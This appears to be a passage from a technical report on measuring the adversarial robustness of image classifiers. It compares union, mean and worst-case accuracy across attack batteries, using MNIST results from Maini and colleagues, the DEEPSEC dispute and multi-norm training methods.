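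S and U are both upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, but U is exact under a weaker condition. S is exact only if a single attack finds an adversarial example for every image that has one within the budget. U is exact if at least one attack in the battery succeeds on each of those images, even if different images require different attacks.

Bundling can also save computing time. If the aim is to measure accuracy, the evaluator can stop working on an image as soon as one attack succeeds. AutoAttack does this, so the accuracy it reports is already a union accuracy over its four attacks. Stopping early leaves the table incomplete, so the evaluator can still compute U but not M or S. The number of successes recorded for each attack also depends on the order in which the attacks run. In the ten-image example where all the attacks succeed on the same three images, all three successes are recorded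 for the first attack, and the others appear useless.

Goodfellow recommends reporting the bundled result to show how strong a defence is, and keeping the separate results for diagnosing problems such as gradient masking.

The paper's worked example uses an MNIST classifier with some resistance to L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. Goodfellow ran PGD with 40 steps and with 1,000 steps, and bundled both with uniform random noise. The 1,000-step attack was stronger than the 40-step one, and the bundle was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone. Adding several random restarts, which is a form of bundling the same attack several times, strengthened the bundle further. The paper reports these results only as curves, with no numbers in the text, and they concern a classifier that can abstain when its confidence is low. They illustrate the method but give little evidence of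 how large the gain usually is.

The small gain is unsurprising because the two versions of PGD are nearly identical. Carlini and colleagues say that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-image worst case. They still recommend the per-image figure, partly because it prevents a common confusion in which classifier 1 does better under one attack, classifier 2 does better under another, and it is unclear which is more robust.

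The gap can be much larger when the battery covers several norms. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports 28.40% accuracy under L1 attacks for a classifier of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The classifier's union accuracy over L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks was 18.23%, so attacks in the other two norms succeeded on another 10% of the images. *Auto-ART* (2026) compared ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended photograph classifiers. Compared with accuracy under L-infinity attacks alone, average accuracy over several norms was 12.3 points lower and worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. The average therefore overstated worst-case accuracy by about 11 points.

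A union over norms also depends on the budget for each one. With a generous L1 budget and tight budgets for the rest, nearly all the failures would come from L1 attacks, so the score would mostly measure L1 robustness. Carlini and colleagues add that defences can only be meaningfully compared under the same threat model. For a union over norms, the evaluator should state that the threat model is an attacker who may use any of the listed norms, each within its stated budget.

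Per-image results can also help in choosing which attacks to run. Scionis and colleagues take the smallest perturbation that any attack in a large pool finds for each image, then look for a set of attacks that comes close to that combined result but needs less computation. They start with no attacks. At each step they either add an attack or give more computing time to one already picked, whichever improves the result most per extra pass through the network. Some attacks ended up with only 100 to 200 passes out of a possible 1,000, because running them for longer rarely helped.

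Scionis and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but an evaluator could use a simpler method with an MNIST table. The evaluator would keep the attack that succeeds on the most images, then repeatedly add the attack that succeeds on the most remaining images, stopping when no attack adds any. In the ten-image example, this keeps all three attacks if they succeed on different images and just one if they succeed on the same images. The evaluator should choose the set of attacks using some classifiers and check it on others.

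### The DEEPSEC dispute

In 2019 Ling, Ji and colleagues presented DEEPSEC at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. DEEPSEC is a software platform with 16 attacks and 13 defences, built so that researchers could compare them on equal terms. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the team generated adversarial images against an undefended network, tested each defended network on those images, and averaged each network's accuracies. NAT, a simple form of adversarial training, had the highest average on CIFAR-10.

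On the project's GitHub page, Carlini (2019) argued in *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* that averaging over attacks misses the purpose of a security evaluation, which is to measure how well a defence withstands the attacks aimed at it. By that standard, NAT should not have come first, because it did worse than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues under every norm when researchers attacked the defences directly.

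*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (Carlini, 2019) explains what DEEPSEC's averages would mean if taken literally. A defence's score of 60% would mean that attacks fail 60% of the time when the attacker picks a norm at random, with a 50% chance of L-infinity, 45% of L2 and 5% of L0, and then picks a random attack from those available for that norm. No real attacker would choose attacks this way.

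A plain average weights each norm by the number of attacks the researchers implemented for it, regardless of how dangerous those attacks are. With L0 weighted at 5%, a defence that failed completely against L0 attacks would lose at most five percentage points from its average.

Carlini had other complaints, several of them about MNIST. DEEPSEC's version of FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of images at a budget of 0.3, while Carlini's succeeded on 66% against the same network. Repeated runs of DEEPSEC's version varied widely, but the paper gave no error bars. Carlini also objected that some budgets were large enough to turn any image grey, and that one attack did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, which should be impossible.

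An average or minimum taken across attacks is fair only if every attack is scored on the same images. DEEPSEC has also been criticised for counting each attack's success rate only over the images that had already fooled the undefended network. Against one defence, a one-step attack called LLC had a success rate of 39% and its many-step version, ILLC, had 16.3%, so the weaker attack looked better. But the 39% came from 134 images and the 16.3% from 1,000, which means LLC succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

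The DEEPSEC team replied in the same thread. They agreed that security is a worst-case guarantee and that no system is perfectly secure in that sense, but said that in practice security is often relative or statistical. For example, people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, although a capable attacker can break into both. The team wanted to tell readers which defences were more secure overall. They also pointed out that the method of Mądry and colleagues protects a network only against perturbations within a strict size limit.

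Carlini answered that worst-case accuracy already measures relative security. On CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept about 45% accuracy under attack, while PixelDefend, which is meant to clean up an image before classifying it, kept 9%. Neither is fully secure, but these figures show without any averaging over attacks that the first is clearly better.

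This seems right to me as far as ranking defences goes, but the Windows comparison isn't empty.

Most computers face existing malware rather than an expert who has studied them, so the share of machines that get infected is an average that weights each attack by how often it occurs. DEEPSEC's average would need similar weights, based on how often people use each attack, but it had none. An evaluator can measure the limits of the protection Mądry's method gives by testing larger perturbation budgets and other norms and reporting the worst case for each.

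Taking the minimum would not have corrected DEEPSEC's figures, however, because DEEPSEC had not run the attacks on the defended networks. Carlini (2019), in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, compared this to testing existing malware on a computer that stores its bytes in a new order. All the malware would fail, but only because none of it was written for that computer.

The DEEPSEC team replied that their paper said near the start that its attackers were unaware of the defences. They added that how well a tailored attack works depends on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given attack is the best one. That is true, but it is a reason to treat the measured accuracy as an upper bound, especially when the attacks are not tailored. Carlini asked them to state the limitation wherever they drew general conclusions, because a speaker at another security conference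 had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work against attackers with full access.

The thread ended without agreement. When ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, last checked the *DEEPSEC* code in August 2024, it listed 15 open issues and no changes since May 2019.

### When an average is the right summary

Each summary is the right score for a particular kind of attacker. M is the expected accuracy against someone who picks one attack at random for each image. S is the accuracy against someone who compares the attacks in advance and uses the best one on every image. U is the accuracy against someone who can try every attack on every image.

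Many attackers would fall somewhere between the first and the last. Suppose f of the k attacks succeed on a given image, and an attacker has time to try m different attacks, chosen at random. The chance that all of them fail is

C(k − f, m) / C(k, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging this over the images gives the expected accuracy. With m = 1 it equals M, and with m = k it equals U. In the ten-image example where the attacks succeed on different images, accuracy falls from 70% with one try to 40% with two and 10% with three. Where they all succeed on the same images, it stays at 70% however many the attacker tries.

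Goodfellow notes that an attacker can't always try everything. A service may ban accounts that submit suspicious images, a classifier may give randomly varying answers, or the attacker may not see the original image until the last moment. Some of these obstacles are easy to get around, since an attacker with a copy of the classifier can test every attack in private and submit only the one that works. An evaluator rarely knows how many tries an attacker will have, so U is the cautious choice.

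A mean makes sense if the evaluator knows how often each attack occurs and has reason to think that these frequencies won't change. The mean should then be weighted, Σⱼ w(j) · A(j), where w(j) is the share of attempts that use attack j. Suppose classifier 1 has accuracies of 95%, 95% and 20% under three attacks, and classifier 2 has 65% under all of them. Classifier 1 has the higher plain mean, 70% against 65%. It also has the higher weighted mean as long as the third attack accounts for less than 40% of attempts. But attackers who notice that the third attack works will use it more, so shares measured before a classifier goes into use may soon be out of date. Once the third attack's share passes 40%, classifier 2 is the better choice.

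Unlike attacks, accidental faults don't become more common because a classifier handles them badly. A machine that reads handwritten digits from forms, for example, will encounter smudges, faint ink and crooked scans at the same rate however well it copes with them. Carlini says that the need for worst-case analysis separates security from ordinary fault tolerance. For the form-reading machine, mean accuracy weighted by how often each fault occurs directly estimates the accuracy its users will see. Union accuracy would be far too pessimistic, because it would count a digit as misread if any possible fault could cause an error.

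If the score is meant to estimate accuracy on smudged forms, the columns of the table have to be faults such as smudges. Averaging over PGD, FAB and the boundary attack does not estimate that accuracy, because smudges are not chosen to fool the classifier. As tests of general robustness, Carlini and colleagues suggest random rotations and shifts, common image corruptions and increasing amounts of Gaussian noise.

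When two classifiers both have a union accuracy of zero, their mean accuracies across attacks may still differ. This is weak evidence that one is more robust, because the difference may come entirely from attacks that no sensible attacker would use. Lowering the budget until at least one classifier has a union accuracy above zero is a better way to compare them.

Union accuracy is an average over images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. The paper compares this to research on whether an attacker can tell if a particular person's record was in a model's training data. Early studies underestimated the risk by reporting the average success rate. Later studies looked at the unusual records that were most exposed.

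Averaging over images is reasonable if the attacker cannot choose the image, as when someone else has filled in the form. An attacker who can choose it, such as someone forging a cheque, will write the digit in whatever style the classifier handles worst. A union accuracy of 90% then offers little protection if the attacker can easily recognise and imitate the other 10% of images.

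## Average, spread and worst case in an MNIST evaluation

Maini and colleagues published each of their MNIST networks' accuracy under each of 15 attacks, along with its union accuracy. The mean and spread can be calculated from the individual accuracies, so these two measures can be compared with union accuracy on real networks. One network has a mean only 6.5 points below the best, but its union accuracy is 3.7%.

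### Six ways to train one design

All six networks use the design that Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST, with two convolutional layers (32 and 64 filters) followed by a layer of 1,024 units. They differ mainly in the attacks used in their adversarial training. Three trained against PGD in a single norm, with a budget of 0.3 for L-infinity, 2.0 for L2 or 10 for L1. The other three trained against attacks in all three norms.

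Two of the multi-norm methods, AVG and MAX, come from Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Both attack each training image three times, once per norm. Let hₚ(x) be the highest loss that the attack in norm p finds for image x within its budget. The two methods then choose the network's parameters to minimise these sums over the training images:

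AVG: Σₓ [h₁(x) + h₂(x) + h∞(x)]

MAX: Σₓ max[h₁(x), h₂(x), h∞(x)]

An AVG network is trained on three altered copies of every image, and a MAX network is trained only on the most damaging of the three. Since MAX training uses the worst case for each image, one would expect it to give better union accuracy, and AVG training to give better accuracy averaged over norms.

MAX runs its three attacks separately and compares them only at the end. Multi steepest descent (MSD), which Maini and colleagues introduced, compares the norms at every step of a single attack. If δₜ is the perturbation after t steps, the next step is

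δ⁽ᵖ⁾ = Πₚ(δₜ + vₚ(δₜ)) for p = 1, 2 and ∞

δₜ₊₁ = whichever of the three δ⁽ᵖ⁾ gives the highest loss

Here vₚ is the PGD step for norm p, and Πₚ moves the result back within that norm's budget. The attack can take an L-infinity step, then an L1 step, then another L-infinity step, and the perturbation always stays within at least one of the three budgets. The attack can therefore find perturbations that three separate runs might miss.

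Croce and Hein (2022) report in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* that AVG and MAX take nearly three times as much computation as training against one norm. MSD takes about twice as much, because its three trial steps share one gradient.

The methods also differ in how much tuning they need. Maini and colleagues trained networks with each of the three multi-norm methods, using 24 combinations of step sizes, and tested them with three PGD attacks and the pointwise attack. Worst-case accuracy was above 50% in about 40% of the MSD runs, but above 40% in only 10% of the MAX runs. AVG was even more sensitive to step size. To get good results from MAX and AVG, they raised the L1 training budget from 10 to 12. They also stopped training the MAX network after four passes through the training images, because further training favoured L-infinity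 robustness and reduced robustness to the other norms. The published MAX and AVG results are therefore better than a typical run would give.

### Fifteen attacks on each network

The table gives the percentage of the first 1,000 test images that each network still classified correctly after each attack. Budgets are the same as in training, except for the L1 change just described. The researchers' own version of PGD took 100 steps for L-infinity and L1, and 200 for L2.

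| Attack | MSD | MAX | AVG | L-infinity only | L2 only | L1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L-infinity, 0.3** | | | | | | |
| PGD (own) | 62.7 | 51.0 | 65.2 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| FGSM | 82.8 | 81.4 | 85.5 | 94.9 | 68.3 | 6.4 |
| PGD (*Foolbox*) | 69.2 | 65.8 | 73.5 | 92.1 | 8.5 | 0.1 |
| Momentum | 71.0 | 70.7 | 76.7 | 92.3 | 11.2 | 0.1 |
| **L2, 2.0** | | | | | | |
| PGD (own) | 70.2 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 38.7 |
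| PGD (*Foolbox*) | 78.4 | 75.6 | 80.3 | 88.9 | 77.9 | 48.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 97.2 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
| Boundary | 72.4 | 73.6 | 71.8 | 18.2 | 81.4 | 62.1 |
| DeepFool | 80.7 | 81.7 | 87.3 | 93.0 | 86.8 | 59.5 |
| Pointwise | 89.6 | 90.8 | 85.9 | 40.6 | 95.1 | 96.7 |
| DDN | 69.5 | 62.5 | 64.6 | 63.9 | 70.5 | 40.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 74.5 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 74.5 | 44.8 |
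| **L1, 10** | | | | | | |
| PGD (own) | 70.4 | 61.2 | 66.5 | 61.8 | 51.1 | 74.6 |
| Salt and pepper | 89.1 | 94.6 | 90.6 | 62.1 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| Pointwise | 70.7 | 65.3 | 45.4 | 5.3 | 83.3 | 89.1 |

The paper also lists two networks from Schott and colleagues, but their figures are not comparable because they come from tests with other budgets.

The network trained only against L-infinity attacks keeps more than 60% accuracy under 12 of the 15 attacks. The exceptions are the boundary attack and the two pointwise entries, which don't use gradients. This network's gradients are misleading, which weakens the attacks that rely on them. Under L2 PGD, the L-infinity network scores 68.8% and the network trained against L2 attacks scores 69.2%. Under the boundary attack, the L-infinity network scores 18.2% and the L2 network scores 81.4%. An evaluator who ran only PGD would conclude that L-infinity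 training protects against L2 attacks about as well as L2 training does.

Under L-infinity PGD, the network trained only against L2 attacks has 0.4% accuracy, and the one trained only against L1 attacks has 0%.

Some attacks have no effect on the worst-case accuracy. Maini and colleagues also report the union accuracy within each norm, and under L-infinity it equals the accuracy against their own PGD for all six networks. So FGSM, the momentum attack and the *Foolbox* version of PGD did not fool any network on an image that their PGD had missed, yet these three attacks make up a fifth of the weight in the plain mean.

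In the other norms, the attacks complement one another. Under L1, the pointwise attack alone reduces the AVG network's accuracy to 45.4%, and the three L1 attacks together reduce it to 39.2%. Under L2, the boundary attack alone reduces the L-infinity network's accuracy to 18.2%, and the eight L2 attacks together reduce it to 13.6%.

The researchers' own L-infinity version of PGD reduced the MAX network's accuracy to 51.0%, while the *Foolbox* version reduced it to 65.8%. A different number of steps or a different step size could easily explain the gap.

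### Mean, spread and union accuracy

Maini and colleagues report union accuracies but no means or standard deviations, so the second and third columns below were calculated for this report from their 15 rows. The standard deviation is the population version, which is the square root of the average squared distance between each accuracy and the mean. It is given in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

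| Training | Mean | Standard deviation | Strongest single attack | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 70.0 | 28.0 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| L2 only | 64.9 | 31.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| L1 only | 50.5 | 35.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MAX | 73.9 | 12.8 | 51.0 | 42.1 |
| AVG | 75.5 | 12.7 | 45.4 | 34.9 |
| MSD | 76.6 | 9.2 | 62.7 | 58.4 |

The L-infinity network is a reasonable fourth by mean accuracy, but its union accuracy is so low that it is close to useless against an attacker who can choose among the 15 attacks. AVG has almost the same mean as MSD, but its union accuracy is 23.5 points lower. AVG also has a higher mean than MAX but a lower union accuracy.

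AVG and MSD have similar means because, as in the ten-image example, the mean ignores how many different images the attacks succeed on. Every success belongs to an image that at least one attack can fool. If q is the average share of the battery that succeeds on such an image, then

1 − M = (1 − U) · q

where M is the mean accuracy and U the union accuracy, as before. Solving for q gives the following:

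| Training | Images that at least one attack fools | Attacks that succeed on such an image, on average | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 96.3% | 4.7 of 15 | 30.0% |
| MAX | 57.9% | 6.8 of 15 | 26.1% |
| AVG | 65.1% | 5.6 of 15 | 24.5% |
| MSD | 41.6% | 8.5 of 15 | 23.4% |

The MSD network has far fewer vulnerable images than the AVG network, but more of the attacks work on each of them, so the two networks' means are almost equal.

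The standard deviation adds some information to the mean. It clearly separates the three single-norm networks, which have standard deviations of 28 points or more, from the three multi-norm ones, and it ranks MSD first. But AVG and MAX have almost the same standard deviation, even though their union accuracies differ by 7.2 points. A reader who knew only the mean and standard deviation would still prefer AVG, which has the lower union accuracy.

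A standard deviation treats unusually high accuracies the same way as unusually low ones. In the MSD column, Gaussian noise contributes the most to the variance, a third of the total, even though the network scores 97.2% there. In the AVG column, the largest contribution, 37%, comes from the L1 pointwise attack, which is a weakness of that network.

If an evaluator added five more copies of the Gaussian noise attack, all with the same result, the L-infinity network's mean accuracy would rise from 70.0% to 77.3%, which is higher than MSD's mean on the original battery. Five extra copies of the L1 pointwise attack would lower it to 53.9%. Its union accuracy is 3.7% in all three cases. If the evaluator added the noise attacks for every network, MSD would still have the higher mean, at 81.7%, but its lead over the L-infinity network would shrink from 6.5 points to 4.5.

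The original battery is uneven, with eight L2 entries against three for L1. Tramèr and Boneh avoid this problem by taking the union accuracy within each norm and then averaging the three results. On Maini and colleagues' figures, this gives 36.0% for the L-infinity network, 55.2% for MAX, 54.8% for AVG and about 65% for MSD. The L-infinity network now looks weak, but the average still doesn't show the difference between MAX and AVG because it doesn't measure whether failures in different norms fall on the same images.

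### How precise the figures are

With 1,000 test images, each published accuracy has a sampling error. If the images were a random sample, an accuracy p would have a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / 1,000)

For MSD's union accuracy of 58.4% this is 1.6 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.1 points either way. The margin is similar for MAX and AVG and about 1.2 points for the L-infinity network. (The first 1,000 images are not in fact a random sample of the test set, and the formula makes no allowance for that.)

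The 23.5-point difference in union accuracy between MSD and AVG is far larger than chance would produce. If the two results came from separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.3 points. Both networks were tested on the same images, so the true margin is probably smaller. The 7.2-point difference between MAX and AVG is also larger than 4.3 points.

The means of AVG and MSD differ by 1.1 points. Each image contributes the share of attacks it survives, which lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error of a mean M over 1,000 images is at most √(M(1 − M) / 1,000), or about 1.4 points here. Calculating it exactly would require the results for each image. The difference could well be chance, so it would be unwise to rank the two networks by their means.

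Sampling error covers only the choice of images. Training is also random, so a second network trained in the same way may do noticeably better or worse. Croce and Hein trained MNIST networks several times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of the union accuracy across runs was 1.3 points for one method and 3.9 for another. Maini and colleagues give results for one network per method, so their margins apply to those networks. The evidence about the methods themselves is weaker, although the search over step sizes also favoured MSD.

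An attack's results can also vary between runs. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of FGSM 16 times and found an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much variation, many of DEEPSEC's comparisons between attacks would not be statistically significant. The worst result from ten restarts should vary less than the result of a single run, and an evaluator can check this by repeating all ten restarts.

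### The trade-off between norms

No multi-norm network matches a single-norm network on the norm that network was trained for. MSD scores 62.7% under L-infinity attacks, compared with 90.3% for the network trained only for that norm. Tramèr and Boneh found the same pattern a year earlier. They tested networks of the same design with the same budgets against eight attacks, including the boundary and pointwise attacks. Each norm's column below gives the worst case over the attacks in that norm.

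| Training | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Average of the three | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 91.1 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 38.2 | 6.8 |
| L2 only | 0.4 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 46.7 | 0.4 |
| L1 only | 0.0 | 50.6 | 78.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 |
| AVG | 76.7 | 58.3 | 53.9 | 63.0 | 49.9 |
| MAX | 71.7 | 56.0 | 62.6 | 63.4 | 52.4 |

To measure how much robustness a network loses by covering several norms, Tramèr and Boneh compare these networks with an ideal one that matches the robustness of the best specialist in each norm. Its average would be (91.1 + 71.8 + 78.5) / 3, or 80.5%. Its union accuracy could be as high as 71.8%, if its failures in the three norms overlapped as much as possible. The MAX network's average is 17 points below the ideal, and its union accuracy is 19 points below that 71.8% maximum.

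They also proved that such a trade-off is unavoidable in one simple classification task. Each example has the label +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features, which are random numbers with an average shifted very slightly, by η, towards the label. Each weak feature is almost pure noise on its own, but together they are informative about the label.

An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η can shift every weak feature so that together they point to the wrong label, while changing the strong feature too little to matter. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but can't also change all the weak ones. After the L-infinity attack on a +1 example or the L1 attack on a −1 example, the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. The two attacked examples are statistically identical, so a classifier is right on one as often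 as it is wrong on the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 100% and average 50%, the same as always giving one answer.

Real digits are much less tidy than the data in the proof, as Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge. The proof shows that a trade-off can come from the data rather than from poor training, but it doesn't measure the size of the trade-off on MNIST. Part of the shortfall on MNIST comes from training, because the AVG and MAX networks learned to mislead the gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks they were trained with, which made that training less effective.

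A union over norms may also leave out combined attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained another MNIST network with MAX to resist both L-infinity noise and rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels. Its union accuracy over the two kinds of attack was 83.8%. Accuracy fell to 62.6% when the attacker could mix the two, using a fraction β of the rotation and shift limits and 1 − β of the noise limit. For example, β = 0.5 allows a rotation of 15 degrees and noise of 0.15.

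Mixing two norms seems to matter less. On a CIFAR-10 network, mixtures of L-infinity and L1 noise only reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for a linear classifier such mixtures are no stronger than the better of the two attacks on each image. They did not test mixtures of norms on MNIST, because misleading gradients would have made the results hard to interpret. An evaluator who reports a union accuracy should state whether the attacker may combine perturbations or must choose one kind for each image.

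### The same networks under weaker and stronger tests

Maini and colleagues retested their MSD network to compare it with Tramèr and Boneh's results. They tried to match Tramèr and Boneh's attacks and left out random restarts. Union accuracy rose from 58.4% to 65.2%. Accuracy rose from 62.7% to 75.9% under L-infinity attacks and from 65.0% to 74.8% under L1 attacks, but stayed at 67.9% under L2 attacks.

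They attribute the difference mainly to restarts and the larger set of attacks, and report that using up to ten restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points across all their networks. They also say that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarts, but Tramèr and Boneh's paper reports 40 restarts for its PGD attacks on MNIST. Comparing MSD's 65.2% with the earlier MAX network's 52.4% therefore probably overstates MSD's advantage.

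In 2022 Croce and Hein tested the released MSD, AVG and MAX networks again, this time with AutoAttack in all three norms. All the union accuracies fell sharply:

| Network | 15-attack battery | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 58.4% | 48.7% | −9.7 |
| AVG | 34.9% | 21.1% | −13.8 |
| MAX | 42.1% | 20.3% | −21.8 |

MSD is still well ahead, but MAX no longer leads AVG. Sampling error could not explain the earlier 7.2-point difference between MAX and AVG, but that difference still depended on the choice of attacks. A margin of error for the sample of images does not account for adversarial examples that an attack fails to find.

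Most of the drop came from L1 attacks. Accuracy under them fell from 52.6% to 25.6% for MAX, from 39.2% to 22.5% for AVG and from 65.0% to 51.0% for MSD. Accuracy under L2 attacks changed by at most two percentage points. This fits the original battery, which had eight L2 attacks but only three L1 attacks, two of them designed to change as few pixels as possible. AutoAttack's L1 version appeared in 2021, so Maini and colleagues could not have used it.

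L-infinity accuracy also fell for two of the networks, by 11.6 points for MAX and 6.6 points for AVG. Four of the 15 entries in the original battery were L-infinity attacks, but they all follow the gradient in much the same way. AutoAttack has 12 entries, four for each norm, and found more failures than the original battery.

MNIST evaluations with more than 20 distinct attacks appear to be rare. DEEPSEC uses 16, about as many as Maini and colleagues. The AutoAttack results suggest that adding attacks would help most if they filled gaps such as the one in L1. Another ten L2 attacks would probably have changed the MSD network's union accuracy very little.

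### Improving the worst case by fine-tuning

Croce and Hein also trained more robust networks of the same design. Their method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), uses either an L1 or an L-infinity attack on each batch of training images. It chooses between the two at random, but more often chooses the one the network currently does worse against.

They leave out L2 for a geometric reason. If a linear classifier resists every perturbation within the L1 budget and every one within the L-infinity budget, it also resists all weighted averages of the two kinds. These averages include every L2 perturbation up to a size of roughly

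√(ε₁ · ε∞)

where ε₁ and ε∞ are the two budgets. With the MNIST budgets, this is √(10 × 0.3), or about 1.7. The result is exact only for linear classifiers (after a small correction to the formula), and Croce and Hein conjecture that it holds approximately for neural networks.

MNIST tests use an L2 budget of 2.0, which is more than 1.7, so E-AT should be somewhat weak under L2 attacks, and it was. Networks trained from scratch with E-AT averaged 56.4% accuracy under L2 attacks and 50.6% union accuracy. A simpler method, which picks one of the three norms at random for each batch, averaged 65.7% and 53.9%.

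Croce and Hein then used E-AT to fine-tune a network already trained against L2 attacks. They raised the training budgets to 14 for L1 and 0.33 for L-infinity, which brings the L2 size in the formula to about 2.15. Before fine-tuning, such networks had a union accuracy of zero, because L-infinity attacks succeeded on almost every image. After five passes through the training images, accuracy averaged 60.6% under L-infinity attacks, 65.9% under L2 and 63.8% under L1. Union accuracy averaged 56.2%, with a best run of 57.5%. Clean accuracy fell from 98.8% to 97.4%.

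Part of the gain over MSD may come from other differences in training, since Croce and Hein used Maini and colleagues' released MNIST networks rather than retraining them. On CIFAR-10, they retrained MSD with their own settings, and its union accuracy rose from 41.4% to 43.9%.

Under AutoAttack, the best fine-tuned network scored 57.5%, which is 8.8 points better than the MSD network's 48.7%. Maini and colleagues published a higher figure for the MSD network, 58.4%, but they measured it with the 15-attack battery.

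## Measuring stability across attacks

A classifier is stable across attacks if its accuracy is roughly the same under each of them. Under the 15 MNIST attacks, the MSD network's accuracy ranges from 62.7% to 97.2% and the L-infinity network's from 5.3% to 98.9%, so the MSD network is clearly more stable. When the difference is smaller, which classifier ranks as more stable depends on the measure, and several of the simple measures can improve when a classifier gets worse.

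### Four simple measures

The figures below are calculated from the accuracies that Maini and colleagues published for each network. The first three columns are in percentage points, and lower values are better. The last column is an accuracy in percent, where higher is better.

| Training | Standard deviation | Range | Mean minus union accuracy | Mean of the three lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 9.2 | 34.5 | 18.2 | 67.1 |
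| MAX | 12.8 | 46.7 | 31.8 | 58.2 |
| AVG | 12.7 | 53.2 | 40.6 | 58.4 |
| L-infinity only | 28.0 | 93.6 | 66.3 | 21.4 |
| L2 only | 31.5 | 98.2 | 64.5 | 6.7 |
| L1 only | 35.5 | 98.9 | 50.5 | 0.1 |

The standard deviation is low when results lie close to their mean, whatever that mean is. If the MSD network's accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 97.2% to 77%, its standard deviation would improve from 9.2 to 7.4, even though the network would be worse.

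The range is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. All six networks are most accurate under Gaussian noise, with accuracies between 97.2% and 98.9%, so the range ranks them in the same order as their accuracy under the strongest single attack. The range also can't shrink when an evaluator adds attacks, so a more thorough test tends to make a classifier look less stable.

The gap between mean and union accuracy depends on individual images as well as on the accuracy under each attack. With M, U and q as before (q is the average share of attacks that succeed on an image that at least one attack can fool),

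M − U = (1 − U)(1 − q)

The gap between mean and union accuracy is the chance that, for a randomly chosen image and attack, the attack fails but another attack in the battery succeeds. It measures how much the mean overstates worst-case accuracy. It is a poor score for ranking classifiers because it falls to zero if every attack succeeds on every vulnerable image. The L1 network has a smaller gap than the L-infinity network (50.5 points against 66.3), but its mean and union accuracy are both lower.

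Averaging a network's three lowest accuracies avoids rewarding failure and depends less on a single run than taking the minimum does. But near-identical attacks can distort the average. The L2 network's three lowest accuracies all come from L-infinity attacks that follow the gradient over many steps, so the average counts one weakness three times. Taking the lowest accuracy within each norm before averaging would solve most of this problem.

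None of the four measures shows whether low accuracy comes from a weak classifier or from an attack that no classifier could resist.

### Allowing for the difficulty of an attack

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that account for attack difficulty. They point out that a single very hard attack can distort both union accuracy and the plain mean. In a ten-class problem, if even the best possible model can only guess under one attack, every model will have a union accuracy below about 10%, however well it resists the other attacks.

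Their competitiveness ratio compares a classifier with the best one for each attack. If A(j) is the classifier's accuracy under attack j and A*(j) is the highest accuracy that any model of the kind under study could reach, the ratio for that attack is

100 · A(j) / A*(j)

A classifier's score under an attack is its accuracy as a percentage of the best model's accuracy under that attack. For example, a classifier with 40% accuracy scores 80 if the best model has 50% accuracy. The average version of the measure is the mean of these scores over all the attacks, and the worst-case version is the lowest score.

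Nobody knows A*(j), so the researchers estimate it. For each attack, they train three copies of ResNet-18 (a fairly small image network) against that attack alone and average their accuracies. A larger network can beat this estimate, so the ratio can exceed 100.

The worst-case version is less strict than it sounds because, like accuracy under the strongest single attack, it can stay high when different attacks fool the classifier on different images.

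### The stability constant

The stability constant measures how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. Dai and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained against L2 perturbations of up to 0.50, whose accuracy should barely change under a perturbation of 0.51.

The definition needs a strength s(j) for each attack, and the benchmark uses the error rate of the ResNet-18 networks trained against it. The constant is then

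L = max |A(t) − A(j)| / |s(t) − s(j)|

Here t is an attack within the classifier's training budget (or no attack), and j is any other attack in the battery. The maximum covers only pairs whose strengths differ by at most α, which the benchmark sets to 3%. Suppose the ResNet-18 networks have an error rate of 30% under a training attack and 32% under a new one, while the classifier's accuracy falls from 60% under the first to 40% under the second. That pair gives a slope of 20/2, or 10. The constant is the steepest slope over all such pairs, and a lower constant is better.

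The published constants for adversarially trained models are very steep slopes, ranging from 457.71 to 5,823. Two accuracies can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, so if strength is also in percentage points, a constant of 5,823 requires two attacks whose strengths differ by less than 0.02 points. That is about five of the 30,000 classifications that three networks make on 10,000 test images. Retraining the three networks could easily move the strengths by more than that, so the constant might change a great deal even though the classifier under test had not changed. Dai and colleagues found that lowering α to 1% or raising it generally made no difference, which would make sense if the steepest slopes come from pairs of attacks that are almost equal in strength.

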